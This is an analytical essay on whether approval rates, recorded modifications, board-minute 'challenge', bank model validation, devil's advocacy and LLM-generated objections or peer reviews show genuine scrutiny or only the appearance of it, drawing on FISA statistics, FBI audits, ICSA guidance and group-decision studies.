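Clarke argues that a high approval rate is weak evidence of neglect, because agencies don't send the court a random sample of the requests they would like to make. He draws on the economics of litigation. The two sides in an ordinary lawsuit can settle if they know how it will end, but an agency that wants a wiretap can only apply or go without. Applications take time, and losing repeatedly before the same judges is embarrassing, so an agency that knows roughly what the judges will accept will file the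 requests that meet their standard and drop the rest. Government lawyers had plenty of practice at predicting the court after 33,900 requests, and in doubtful cases the judge tells them what to expect.

Suppose agents want 100 wiretaps, of which a strict court would approve 60 and a lenient court 95 (the numbers are invented). If the government can predict this, it files 60 applications with the strict court and 95 with the lenient one, and both courts approve 100%. The courts differ only in how many wiretaps the agents wanted but never requested, 40 under the strict court and 5 under the lenient one, and neither official count includes those.

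As evidence, Clarke looks at other proceedings in which judges hear only one side. Judges approved 99.93% of 50,419 requests for criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012. In the year to September 2008, they approved 760 of 763 requests for search warrants that let the police delay telling the target. Walton had also written that the approval rate for criminal wiretaps was higher than his own court's, citing five refusals among 13,593 requests from 2008 to 2012. Over the longer periods that Clarke covers, the wiretap rate was slightly lower than the court's, but the difference is tiny either way.

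Judges may be rubber-stamping the criminal requests as well, an objection Clarke concedes is credible. Criminal wiretaps also have a later check that the surveillance court's orders generally lack. Prosecutors usually use the evidence at trial, where the defendant can ask the judge to exclude it.

Clarke explains how a strict court could refuse almost nothing. His argument doesn't show that this court is strict, because a lenient court would have the same approval rate. He concludes that the debate should be about what the court approves, not how often, and he expects reforms to barely change the rate. If he is right, Congress can't use the rate to judge whether its reforms worked.

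### What a modification might amount to

Judges now use the modification rate to defend the court publicly. Swift (2026), in *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*, reports a March 2026 talk by James Boasberg, a former presiding judge of the court. Boasberg said that about 20% of applications have to change before the court approves them. He said judges ask, for example, how the government knows that the target, and not his wife, will use a particular computer. Such questions bear directly on probable cause, but the answer may lead to a change only in the application, which the Administrative Office would not count.

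The count also gives every modification the same weight. Cutting an order from 90 days to 30 adds one to the total, as does adjusting a reporting requirement. The Administrative Office's report for 2024 divides the modifications by section of the statute, but not by how much they restricted the surveillance. If most of the 82 modifications in 2025 were minor, the total greatly overstates how much the court interfered. But in each of the 15 partial denials, the court must have refused the government a target, place or method it had requested.

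A modification rate would also be easier to game than a refusal rate. A government lawyer who expected the judge to narrow every request could ask for more than the agency needed. The changes would look like scrutiny, but the agency would still get what it wanted. None of the published statistics or letters shows that this has happened.

The yearly reports listed 34 modifications for all of 2013, while Walton reported them in 24.4% of matters in one quarter of that year. The figures differ because Walton counted changes to drafts, which the yearly reports left out, so the gap is likewise no evidence that anyone invented rejections or objections. Investigators with the right clearance could look for manufactured rejections in the staff attorney's analysis and the judge's notes on each application, which the court keeps in case the government seeks a renewal.

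The number of modifications later rose from 19 in 2014 to 80 in 2015, according to America's *Court Never Says No* (2016), which cites Reuters. The court still approved all 1,457 applications for electronic surveillance that it received in 2015. If both counts used the same method, either the court changed more of the final applications or the government fixed fewer problems before filing. Press criticism may have led the judges to read applications more carefully, but that would still be a real change in their review.

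### What auditors found in the files

Judges who ask good questions can still approve an application whose facts are wrong. The court relies on the government's declaration that the facts are sound, and nobody at the hearing represents the person who might dispute them. In November 2000 the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications, and the FBI responded the next year with checks called the Woods Procedures. An agent fills a Woods File with a supporting document for each factual statement in an application. A supervisor reviews the file, and both sign a form confirming that the documents support the statements.

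The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court approved all four, but the Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, reported in December 2019 that each contained significant errors or omissions. The Justice Department later concluded that the government had lacked probable cause in at least two of them.

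In one of the errors, the applications overstated the reliability of Christopher Steele, an FBI source. The Woods Procedures required agents to get the description of Steele approved by his handling agent. They didn't, and the handling agent told the Inspector General that he would have rejected the description. A judge could have read the application carefully without discovering this.

The Inspector General then checked whether the problem was more widespread. His staff visited eight FBI field offices and selected 29 applications concerning US persons that the court had approved in fiscal years 2015 through 2019. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) gives the early results. The FBI couldn't find the original Woods File for four of the applications, and for three of those it didn't know whether one had ever existed. In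 each of the other 25, the auditors found apparent errors or inadequately supported statements, an average of about 20 per application.

After its own review with the FBI, the Justice Department told the court about 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. The auditors counted another 209 statements that lacked proper support in the Woods File, although the FBI later found support for them elsewhere. The department sorted the errors it reported as follows.

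| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 4 | Omitted that the target had made remarks in support of an organization to provoke the police |
| Departs from the source document | 93 | Named the wrong country, on the wrong continent, for a target's trip |
| Wrong date | 42 | Gave November 2015 for a records check made in July |
| Typographical | 38 | Quoted "I'll be ready" as "will be ready" |
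| No support found anywhere | 17 | Said a source's information came from the target's family member |
| Wrong source of information | 15 | Credited social media with something an informant had reported |

### How many of the errors mattered

The Justice Department replied that only four of the 209 errors were material, meaning they could have influenced the court's decision on probable cause, and that even those four had not undermined it. The FBI added that the first 14 applications contained about 2,651 factual statements and that the review had flagged 64 of them, or 2.4%. If the department is right, the court reached the correct result in all 29 cases, and a better check of the facts would have changed the text of many applications without stopping any of them.

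However, the department's Office of Intelligence, which drafts the applications and files them with the court, decided which errors were material. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General made no judgment about materiality, but it objected to how the FBI had described the errors in public. In July 2020 the FBI said that the 201 non-material errors known at the time included minor misspellings and slight date inaccuracies, but did not mention that 124 were of other kinds. The department classed the trip to the wrong continent as a non-material error. In another case, an FBI field office dismissed the auditors' concern as "subjective", and the Office of Intelligence later found a material omission.

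The audit is also weaker evidence than it appears, whether it is read as reassuring or alarming. The auditors chose the 29 applications by judgment from more than 700 submitted by the eight offices, and they warned that the results can't be projected onto the rest. Even if the sample had been random, finding no invalid orders among 29 would be compatible with nearly one in ten being invalid. The auditors also mainly compared each application with its file, and didn't set out to look for relevant facts the FBI had omitted. Omissions were a large part of what went wrong in the Page applications, so a cleaner result from this audit is only partly reassuring. The Page applications weren't typical either, since they all concerned one target in an unusually controversial investigation.

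Neither official count could have revealed these errors, because both rely on what the government tells the court. The audit doesn't show what share of errors the court catches either, because it covered only approved applications, and nobody knows how many errors the government had already fixed in drafts after the court asked questions.

### Signatures, rebuilt files and advance notice

The auditors could check an agent's work by comparing the file with the application, but they generally found no trace of the supervisor's review except a signature. There were more than 400 failures to follow the procedures in 29 applications, so many of these reviews must have been poor. Some supervisors may have signed without matching each statement to a document, but the auditors couldn't tell them from supervisors who read the whole file and missed the errors.

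The FBI then inventoried the Woods Files for more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020. The auditors concluded from the FBI's records that at least 183 files had been missing or incomplete, yet the FBI reported to the court that it had accounted for 100% of about 7,146 files. An FBI official told the auditors that if a field office rebuilt a file before the deadline, the FBI counted it as "accounted for" without mentioning the repair. The auditors didn't accuse the FBI of deception, but they found the reports too imprecise for the court to judge how far agents had failed to follow the procedures. Even if a file assembled years later shows that the facts had support, it can't show that anyone checked them before the surveillance began.

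One field office complained that the attention to files was diverting effort from accuracy on material issues to "the creation of picture perfect Woods binders". The auditors took the complaint as a sign that some staff were playing down the failures, which seems right given what the files contained. The complaint also describes something like what Power called colonization, in which the audit reshapes the work.

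The Justice Department's lawyers ran their own accuracy reviews of at least one application at each of 25 to 30 field offices a year. They used to tell the offices in advance which applications they would examine, and FBI policy recommended that supervisors recheck those files first. emptywheel's *Cross Filings* (2020), a post on a national security blog, points out that a review with advance notice tests the accuracy of the paperwork and not whether agents follow the procedure. The post suggests collecting a sample of files without notice and then visiting the office, where agents could still produce documents they had kept elsewhere. By then, according to emptywheel, the department had told the court that it would stop announcing its selections for reviews after September 30, 2020. The FBI also stopped letting its field lawyers choose the applications for their own twice-yearly reviews.

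Even with these advantages, the field offices' files had problems. The auditors read 34 reports from the two kinds of review and found about 390 issues in them, none of which the reviewers had classed as material. The auditors concluded that supervisors had either skipped the recommended recheck or done it badly.

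## Company boards and banks: challenge written for the regulator

Auditors could compare an FBI application with the source documents in its Woods File. A company's board minutes, however, are often the only record of what its directors said at a meeting, and the company writes them itself. Regulators read the minutes to see whether directors questioned management before agreeing to its proposals. In corporate governance, this questioning is called "challenge".

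Executives propose most of what a board decides and supply most of the information about it. Non-executive directors, who don't work in the business, are supposed to stop a bad plan before it reaches customers or patients. If a bad plan goes ahead and fails, the regulator has to work out whether those directors took reasonable care, usually without having attended the meetings.

ICSA's *Minute taking* (2017) is guidance from the UK professional body for company secretaries, the officials who organize board meetings and usually write the minutes. UK law requires companies to keep minutes for at least ten years and treats them as evidence of what happened at the meeting unless someone proves otherwise, but it leaves their format to the company. ICSA had heard that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, and NHS Improvement, which then oversaw hospital trusts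 in England, looked for evidence of challenge in minutes. It also noted that companies increasingly wrote minutes for outside readers as well as for themselves.

Individual directors have a stake in these records too. Under the Senior Managers Regime, senior people in UK banks can be personally liable for failures in their areas. One respondent to ICSA's consultation said that regulators used minutes to assess individual board members, which is difficult if the minutes don't name them. In many cases directors ask to be named. A recorded question can therefore protect the person who asked it, even if the answer made no difference to the decision. Another respondent warned that naming people changes what they say, and may stop a director from asking an expert to explain a report in simple terms. Without that explanation, the director may not understand the report well enough to challenge it.

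### How a recorded challenge comes apart from a real one

ICSA suggests wording such as "robust discussion about x, with considerable challenge around a, b, c and d" for a meeting that ends in dissent. The wording is meant to summarize an argument that took place, but a secretary could also use it for a meeting where four directors each asked a polite question and accepted the answer.

The table sets out how a board could produce such a record, and how much of the process ICSA documents.

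| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A few people settle the matter before the meeting | Documented as a concern: ICSA warns that the full board's discussion might then be "stage-managed" |
| Directors agree their questions beforehand | Inferred; ICSA describes meetings to discuss agendas and prepare, which it considers helpful |
| Staff draft the answers, and the minutes that record them, before the meeting | Partly documented: lawyers or secretaries draft minutes in advance for meetings that formalize a transaction. Drafting answers to directors' questions is inferred |
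| The secretary minutes a routine question as challenge | Inferred; the suggested wording would allow it |
| Directors edit the draft to look better | Documented: a respondent said this sometimes happens |
| The secretary destroys the original notes | Documented: about two-thirds of the company secretaries in ICSA's research did so once the board had approved the minutes |

Most of these steps can be innocent. If directors send their questions ahead, the finance team can bring the figures to the meeting instead of promising them for the next one. Lawyers can draft minutes for a transaction in advance because the board has often made the real decision at an earlier meeting. ICSA insists that directors still hold the later meeting and that the secretary add any substantial discussion to the draft.

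Suppose a bank's chair wants approval for a new type of loan and knows that the regulator will read the minutes. She asks four directors to raise one question each, and the risk team writes the answers beforehand. The minutes accurately record four challenges and four satisfactory replies. This scripting makes the review meaningless only if the directors would have accepted any answer. If one of them would have held up the loan over a bad answer, the scripting did little harm. The minutes can't show which is true, because all four answers were satisfactory.

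ICSA doesn't identify any board that staged challenge for a regulator, so the full sequence is a reconstruction. Staged challenge would also be hard to detect from the records boards keep. ICSA recommends destroying the secretary's notes promptly after the minutes are approved, because a court could order the company to disclose them. Of 78 respondents who answered a question about audio recordings of board meetings, 51 opposed them and only eight were in favor. A third of the opponents thought recording might stifle debate. They may be right, but without notes or a recording, an investigator has only the minutes the board approved.

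ICSA tells company secretaries to keep regulators' needs in mind when writing minutes, but not to make those needs the main purpose. It expects regulators to be "highly suspicious" of minutes obviously written to satisfy them, though regulators would spot clumsy minutes more easily than well-prepared ones.

Minutes can also make a board look less careful than it is. ICSA reports that participants at seminars the FCA's predecessor held for financial firms in the winter of 2010 said that challenge often happened outside formal board discussions and that the regulator relied too heavily on minutes. The regulator's panel agreed that supervisors should also look at committee meetings, informal conversations, the quality of board papers, and the firm's controls.

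Agreed actions are probably better evidence of challenge than descriptions of the debate. ICSA recommends recording who must do what, and any deadline the board set. If directors ask for a missing cost estimate, the papers for the next meeting should show whether they got it. A board could still assign itself trivial actions, but it would have to carry them out or explain why it hadn't.

### Effective challenge to bank models

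American bank regulators developed a more demanding standard for models, meaning quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7, calls for "effective challenge", defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, also gives effective challenge its own heading in its guidance for supervisors on risk culture.

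The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7) in 2011. It makes effective challenge depend on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers, whom banks call validators, generally should not have built the model or have a stake in whether it passes. They need the technical skill to criticize it and some familiarity with the business that uses it. They also need authority to challenge developers and take problems to someone senior enough to get them fixed, because without it even a skilled and honest validator's correct objections could have no effect.

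The standard covers what happens after an objection as well as whether someone raised it. A validator who files one objection that keeps the bank from using a bad model has more influence than one who files 40 that change nothing. The guidance suggests that influence may be demonstrated by "a pattern of actual instances" in which validation led the bank to make appropriate changes to a model or its use. If validation finds significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model until it resolves them, or should use it only under very tight constraints.

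The guidance also explains why a count of sincere objections could mislead. Managers who use a model are more likely to question results that hurt them than results that help them. A bank could therefore hear plenty of sincere criticism while missing errors that made its performance look better. The regulators recommend also seeking criticism from people outside the business line. They treat frequent overrides of a model's output as a sign that the model may need revision, rather than as a sign of vigilance.

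Banks have another advantage over most boards, because they can later compare a model's forecasts with what happened. A value-at-risk model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed only rarely, such as $10 million on 1% of trading days. In a year of 250 trading days, the bank should then expect two or three losses above $10 million. If the model were right and the days were independent, ten or more would occur in fewer than one year in a thousand. A bank that had ten would have good reason to reopen the validation, although the cause might be a change in the market rather than an error that validators missed.

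Like the surveillance court's modification rate, a pattern of changes could become a target. Developers could, for instance, leave obvious flaws for validators to find. SR 11-7 partly avoids this because its test is whether the changes were appropriate, but an examiner has to understand the changes to judge that. The guidance also encourages banks to link validators' pay to the quality of their work, which could backfire if a bank measured quality by the number of problems reported. These are possibilities, and the guidance describes no case of a bank gaming the standard.

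JPMorgan Chase's trading losses in 2012 show why the conditions matter. The bank lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives after its model reviewers approved a new value-at-risk model that showed much lower risk for the portfolio. The bank's task force reported in 2013 that the reviewers had been under pressure to approve the model quickly, and so may have been more willing to overlook operational flaws. It also found a spreadsheet error that made the risk look smaller. This looks like a failure of incentives and influence, though the missed error suggests the technical checking was poor too.

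In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with the two other federal bank regulators, replaced SR 11-7. It keeps the concept of effective challenge and lists its conditions as expertise, sufficient independence, and the organizational standing and influence to bring about change. Incentives are no longer among these conditions and now appear under conflicts of interest. The sections on validation and governance no longer mention a pattern of changed models as evidence of influence, although the definition of effective challenge still requires reviewers to bring about appropriate changes.

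The new guidance is also non-binding. *Agencies Issue Revised Model Risk Guidance*, a notice from the FDIC, the regulator that insures bank deposits, states that non-compliance won't result in supervisory criticism. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Removing the threat of criticism for non-compliance may give banks less reason to stage challenge for examiners, but also less reason to pay for genuine challenge.

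The revised standard doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents because the Federal Reserve considers them too new and fast-changing. The Federal Reserve expects banks to use their existing risk management to choose controls for these systems. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information on them.

### Compliance for show

Challenge recorded in meeting minutes can be a form of decoupling, a gap between an organization's formal procedures and its actual work. Sociologists and legal scholars have studied such gaps closely in American employment law. Congress banned workplace discrimination in 1964, but the law's general wording left employers unsure how to show they complied.

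In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), Lauren Edelman traced when 52 organizations adopted particular personnel practices. She found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s had made arbitrary treatment of employees a threat to an organization's legitimacy, and she used this to explain the spread of due process at work, including formal grievance procedures. The timing helps to show why employers adopted these procedures, but not whether they then treated employees more fairly.

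Edelman, Erlanger and Lande (1991) interviewed the staff who handled discrimination complaints and found that they tended to treat the complaints as ordinary management problems. An employee might get a workable solution that way, perhaps faster than from a court, without anyone deciding whether the employer had broken the law.

Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) develops this research into a theory of symbolic compliance, in which a company's structures signal attention to the law whether or not they achieve its aims. Judges repeatedly see the same policies and procedures and come to treat them as compliance, so companies help set the standard that courts apply to them. *When Organizations Rule*, a 2011 article by Edelman and four co-authors, tested part of this theory on 1,024 federal civil rights opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the presence of such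 structures without examining how they worked. They did this most often when the employee had little clout or when the legal question concerned something they couldn't observe directly. Similarly, a regulator can't directly observe whether directors paid attention.

Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), focused more on companies that deliberately copy the signs of compliance. US law often reduces or removes liability for companies that can show they have an "effective" compliance program. Krawiec argued that the signs of effectiveness are "easily mimicked", while courts have trouble telling whether a program works, especially after something has gone wrong. A company that profits from misconduct can then use a program to protect itself from liability without changing its behavior. Honest companies also pay for programs of doubtful value, because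 courts may treat them harshly if they have none.

Her legal evidence comes largely from harassment cases. In some of them, the Supreme Court allows an employer a defense if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use the help it offered. Some lower courts came close to treating a written policy as enough on its own, though the Supreme Court never said it was. In a 2002 case, an employer won with a policy, a complaint procedure that the employee hadn't used, and a two-hour training session. In a 2000 case, an employee had complained informally to three managers, but the court held that the company couldn't be said to know about the harassment because she hadn't used the channels named in its policy. Also in 2000, a third court ruled that an employer with no specific harassment policy could never show reasonable care.

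These cases show that courts rewarded the paperwork, but they don't show how often it failed to prevent harassment. Krawiec found little evidence that compliance programs reduce misconduct and a growing body of evidence that they don't. Such evidence is hard to interpret because companies with more violations may adopt more programs, and a complaints line that works will reveal more violations. Krawiec also accepted that most managers probably want to obey the law and may use these programs to do so.

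Companies can comply symbolically without being dishonest. In a review of Edelman's book, Krawiec named three factors that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries such as lawyers who interpret the law for companies. Krawiec considered these factors especially prominent in financial regulation. All three are present when regulators look for evidence of challenge in meeting minutes. Nobody has defined how much challenge is enough or counted the bad decisions it prevented, and lawyers and company secretaries turn the demand into standard wording. Value-at-risk models are less prone to this problem because banks can check the forecasts against actual losses.

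### When an empty form gains substance

Defenders of such forms can reply that an organization may come to follow a procedure it adopted for show. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) followed a post-communist government agency that adopted a new policy on paper while its managers carried on as before. To keep up appearances, the agency hired people who could run the official system, and they tended to believe in it. As their numbers grew, the agency's practice moved closer to the policy.

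A second example comes from employment law. Edelman and Petterson's *Symbols and Substance in Organizational Response to Civil Rights Law* (1999) found that equal opportunity offices didn't increase workforce diversity on their own. But employers with such offices were more likely to run recruitment programs aimed at women and minorities, and those programs did increase it. An office that began as a symbol may have helped produce real change, or more committed employers may have been more likely to have both the office and the programs. Tilcsik's study is better evidence that symbols can lead to real change because he could trace the change over time, but he studied only one agency, so we can't tell how often it happens.

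Neither study concerned boards, but the same thing could plausibly happen to minuted challenge. In 2017 the UK Corporate Governance Code expected directors with unresolved concerns to make sure the minutes recorded them. A board might adopt that rule for appearances, and a worried director could later use it to record an objection that the chair would have preferred to leave out. ICSA wants secretaries to have the confidence, and the chair's support, to resist changes that would make the minutes inaccurate. A secretary who resists such changes could make the record more accurate even at a company that only wanted it to look good.

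In the agency Tilcsik studied, people who believed in the policy became numerous enough to change how the agency worked. To change in a similar way, a board that scripts its questions would need directors who want real answers and have enough standing to delay a decision until they get them. If the chair replaces directors who depart from the script, the questioning will probably remain a formality.

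## Assigned devil's advocates and machine-written objections

A board whose members all agree can appoint one of them to argue the other side. The Catholic Church made this a formal office in 1587, requiring a church lawyer, popularly known as the devil's advocate, to argue against each proposed saint. Pope John Paul II reduced the role in 1983, but when the Church considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it still heard from Christopher Hitchens, a writer who sincerely believed she was a fraud.

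Unlike Hitchens, who believed his objections, a devil's advocate might not have believed the case he argued. Psychologists have tested whether this difference matters to the people who hear the arguments. Their results are relevant to what an approval gate gains from objections that nobody believes, which language models can now write in seconds.

### The same arguments with and without conviction

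Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues published two experiments on devil's advocates in 2001. In the first, which Nemeth describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer, with the task of agreeing on compensation for pain and suffering. The researchers had chosen a case in which people favor a low sum, and no participant started above $150,000. The researchers had also programmed all the messages. Each participant read that two others shared her view, then saw the third either agree or argue for a high award. Some participants believed that this dissenter was giving his own opinion and others believed that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate, but his arguments were the same in both cases.

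Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers sorted the thoughts by whether they were original or paraphrased, and by which side they supported. People who faced the apparently sincere dissenter had the most original thoughts and weighed both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the low award they already favored.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers then tested whether a devil's advocate would do better if the group knew what she believed. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, while the researchers' accomplice typed dissenting comments from a fixed script. In one condition, she appeared to speak for herself. In the other three, the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and the group knew that she agreed with her assigned position, knew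 that she disagreed with it, or knew nothing about her view. The researchers counted the solutions participants proposed afterwards and rated their quality. Only the dissenter who seemed to speak for herself led people to propose more solutions, and more creative ones. An advocate did no better when the group knew that she believed her case.

That is surprising, because the words and the apparent belief were the same in this comparison and only the assignment differed. Nemeth's explanation is that people respond differently to someone who is playing a part because they know they can't change that person's position.

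The accomplice followed a script in every condition, so the experiment measured the effect of what listeners believed about the dissenter, not the effect of real conviction. A scripted objection at a release board might stimulate some real thought as long as the other members believe it is sincere. A sincere objection might do less good than it should if the board has a known objection quota, because members may think their colleague is objecting only to help meet it. Nemeth didn't test a quota, but a known quota is fairly similar to a known assignment.

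Neither experiment shows that sincere dissent leads to correct decisions. Nobody can say what the right compensation was, and a group that comes up with more solutions can still choose a bad one. Nemeth's account also leaves out sample sizes and effect sizes, so it shows the direction of the difference but not how large or certain it was.

### Groups whose members really disagreed

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied dissent without actors. The researchers asked 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies which of the available alternatives they preferred, then put them in groups of three. In some groups everyone preferred the same alternative, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how far each group looked for information that supported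 its favorite and avoided information that didn't. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. Confidence seems to be an important part of the explanation, presumably because a group with a dissenter is less sure of itself and has more reason to check.

Unlike Nemeth's experiment, this one can't separate the effect of sincerity from the effect of content, because people who really disagree may also have different arguments. But it is closer to a real meeting, and it suggests that who sits on a board matters more than which roles the board assigns them.

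In a later experiment, reported in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring task with a correct answer. Each member had only part of the information about the four candidates, and the group could identify the best one only by combining what its members knew. Groups made better decisions if their members had started with different preferences, mainly because they discussed the information more intensively. Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, notes that this was true even when no member had initially preferred the right candidate. A dissenter can therefore be useful even when wrong, as Nemeth also argues.

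Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep putting money into a failing course of action. Groups of three divided money between two alternatives over several rounds. Escalation fell in groups that had real disagreement and also used a devil's advocate, possibly because the assigned role kept the group from smoothing the disagreement over. The result may matter for AI developers, who decide whether to release a model after spending months and a great deal of money on it, although abandoning a project early can also be a mistake.

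### The case for an assigned critic

The main practical argument for a substitute for real dissent is that boards can't always find a member who disagrees, a point Klocke makes about organizations in general. He tested two substitutes, which taught groups about common errors in group discussion and had them do an exercise that demonstrated the errors. The groups then discussed more information but didn't make better decisions.

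In a 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people who received a devil's advocate's critique made better decisions than people who received only an expert's recommendation. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) reports a later experiment in which groups with such a critique considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation. They also did better than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which the critic presents a rival plan as well.

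Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with consensus-seeking discussion among fast-rising middle managers. Managers who used either technique made better decisions and reported re-examining their own assumptions more, but they were less accepting of their group's decisions. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that when each member held a clue the others lacked, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal friction.

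Much of the conflict with Nemeth's results arises because she compared an assigned critic with a sincere one, while most of these experiments compared an assigned critic with none. An assigned critic can be better than no critic and worse than a sincere one. But the different comparisons don't explain why Nemeth's participants defended their first view when they faced a devil's advocate, while Schweiger's managers said they had reconsidered theirs.

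The form of the criticism may explain the rest. *Structuring conflict in individual, face-to-face, and computer-mediated group decision making* explains that the devil's advocate in the business experiments was often a written report questioning the assumptions behind a recommendation. Such a report can contain something the group hadn't thought of. Nemeth had to give every group the same arguments to isolate the effect of sincerity, so her advocates couldn't help by finding new facts. If this explanation is right, an assigned critic is useful for what she finds, and good material can outweigh her lack of conviction. Researchers could test this by giving some groups written critiques and others sincere dissenters, on the same task with a known right answer.

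The quality of the critique matters too. *Structuring conflict in individual, face-to-face, and computer-mediated group decision making* (1995) compared a calm, objective critique with an emotional, carping one. People who read the objective critique made better decisions. Groups that met in person and received the carping critique considered the fewest alternatives, agreed fastest and reached the worst solutions. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, 1994) found that devil's advocacy led to worse recommendations in groups whose members tended to think in less complex ways, although the study covered only 25 groups.

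In an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, that requires a memo against each stock it has decided to buy. Someone spends several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong and then has to answer questions about them. Nemeth considers this about as close to real dissent as a group can get without a dissenter. She offers no measured results, but the memo fits the explanation above because it takes enough work to turn up something new. A release board could require the same kind of memo before approving a model, and would learn more from it than from six prepared questions in the minutes.

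### Language models in the role

Playing devil's advocate is unpleasant, because the critic has to annoy colleagues on behalf of a view she may not hold. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people given this role made weak or superficial arguments, and proposes giving it to an AI agent instead. It describes an earlier experiment in which a language model challenged the conclusions of groups that were predicting risks. The groups examined the information more carefully, and their decisions improved under the right conditions. However, the tasks had answers that researchers could check, which a release board rarely has when it votes.

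*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes the instructions for a model that plays devil's advocate while a group chooses among applicants. The model has to identify the group's favorite, pick a rival, and give strong reasons for the rival in no more than 75 words, without making up facts. It does this whether the favorite is the best applicant or the worst, so the group can learn only from the reasons it gives, not from the fact that it objected. A board that logged these objections would have a recorded challenge for every decision, good or bad.

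Group members may still like having the model there. In the experiment behind *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a participant in the junior role said the model made them feel less alone: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another wondered whether the extra mental effort was worth it if the group would reach the same decision anyway.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, ran a larger test with 96 people in 24 groups. Each group had three members in senior roles and one in a junior role, and discussed problems such as whom to promote to team leader. In one condition, a model joined the chat every eight messages with a counterargument, usually phrased as a question. In another, the junior member could send the model a private objection, which it reworded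 and posted as its own. The model still posted its own counterarguments, so that the seniors couldn't tell which of its messages came from the junior member.

The model's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and raised satisfaction. When juniors could send objections through the model, they participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Lee and colleagues had expected juniors to feel safer with their objections disguised as the model's. The study measured safety, engagement, satisfaction and workload, so its results don't show whether any of the groups made better decisions.

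The disguise also prevents an auditor who later reads the system's transcript from telling which objections a person actually held. The senior members can't tell during the meeting either, and they may dismiss the junior's real concern as another automatic prompt. Lee and colleagues warn that relaying objections this way could obscure human dissent or lead people to discount it.

Disagreement among several models doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Participants in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) made a judgment, saw predictions from three or five AI advisers, and then decided again. They relied less on the majority when the advisers disagreed, but they didn't necessarily become more accurate, since this helps only when the majority is wrong.

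### Machine-written reviews at AI conferences

Reviewers for AI conferences already use language models on a large scale. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences, received 11,603 submissions in 2025, 61% more than the year before. It assigned each paper about four reviewers, each of whom scored it and listed its strengths and weaknesses. The conference depends on these objections to decide what to accept, but reviewers have little time to write them.

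Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites this estimate and notes that it has not been peer-reviewed. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared Pangram's detector, EditLens, with a new one on reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers.

| Classification | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
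|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Written by a person and refined by AI | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

One detector's estimate of the share of fully AI-generated reviews is almost five times the other's. Nobody knows who wrote these reviews, so the comparison can't show which detector is right. EditLens matched about 70% of Sem-Detect's "fully human" and "fully AI-generated" labels. Both detectors classified more than half of the reviews as involving AI in some way, which is a safer conclusion than either estimate of the fully AI-generated share.

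*Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) trained a detector on reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, along with AI-generated ones. The share of ICLR reviews it flagged rose each year between 2022 and 2025. The detector had correctly classified all 160 human reviews and all 160 AI-generated reviews from 2021, but it had been trained on those same reviews. Even on new reviews, a perfect score on 160 human ones would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 2%. The detector may also be less accurate on later reviews, because newer models write differently, as do people who read a lot of model output. The upward trend is still believable, since everyone would expect the use of these tools to have grown a lot.

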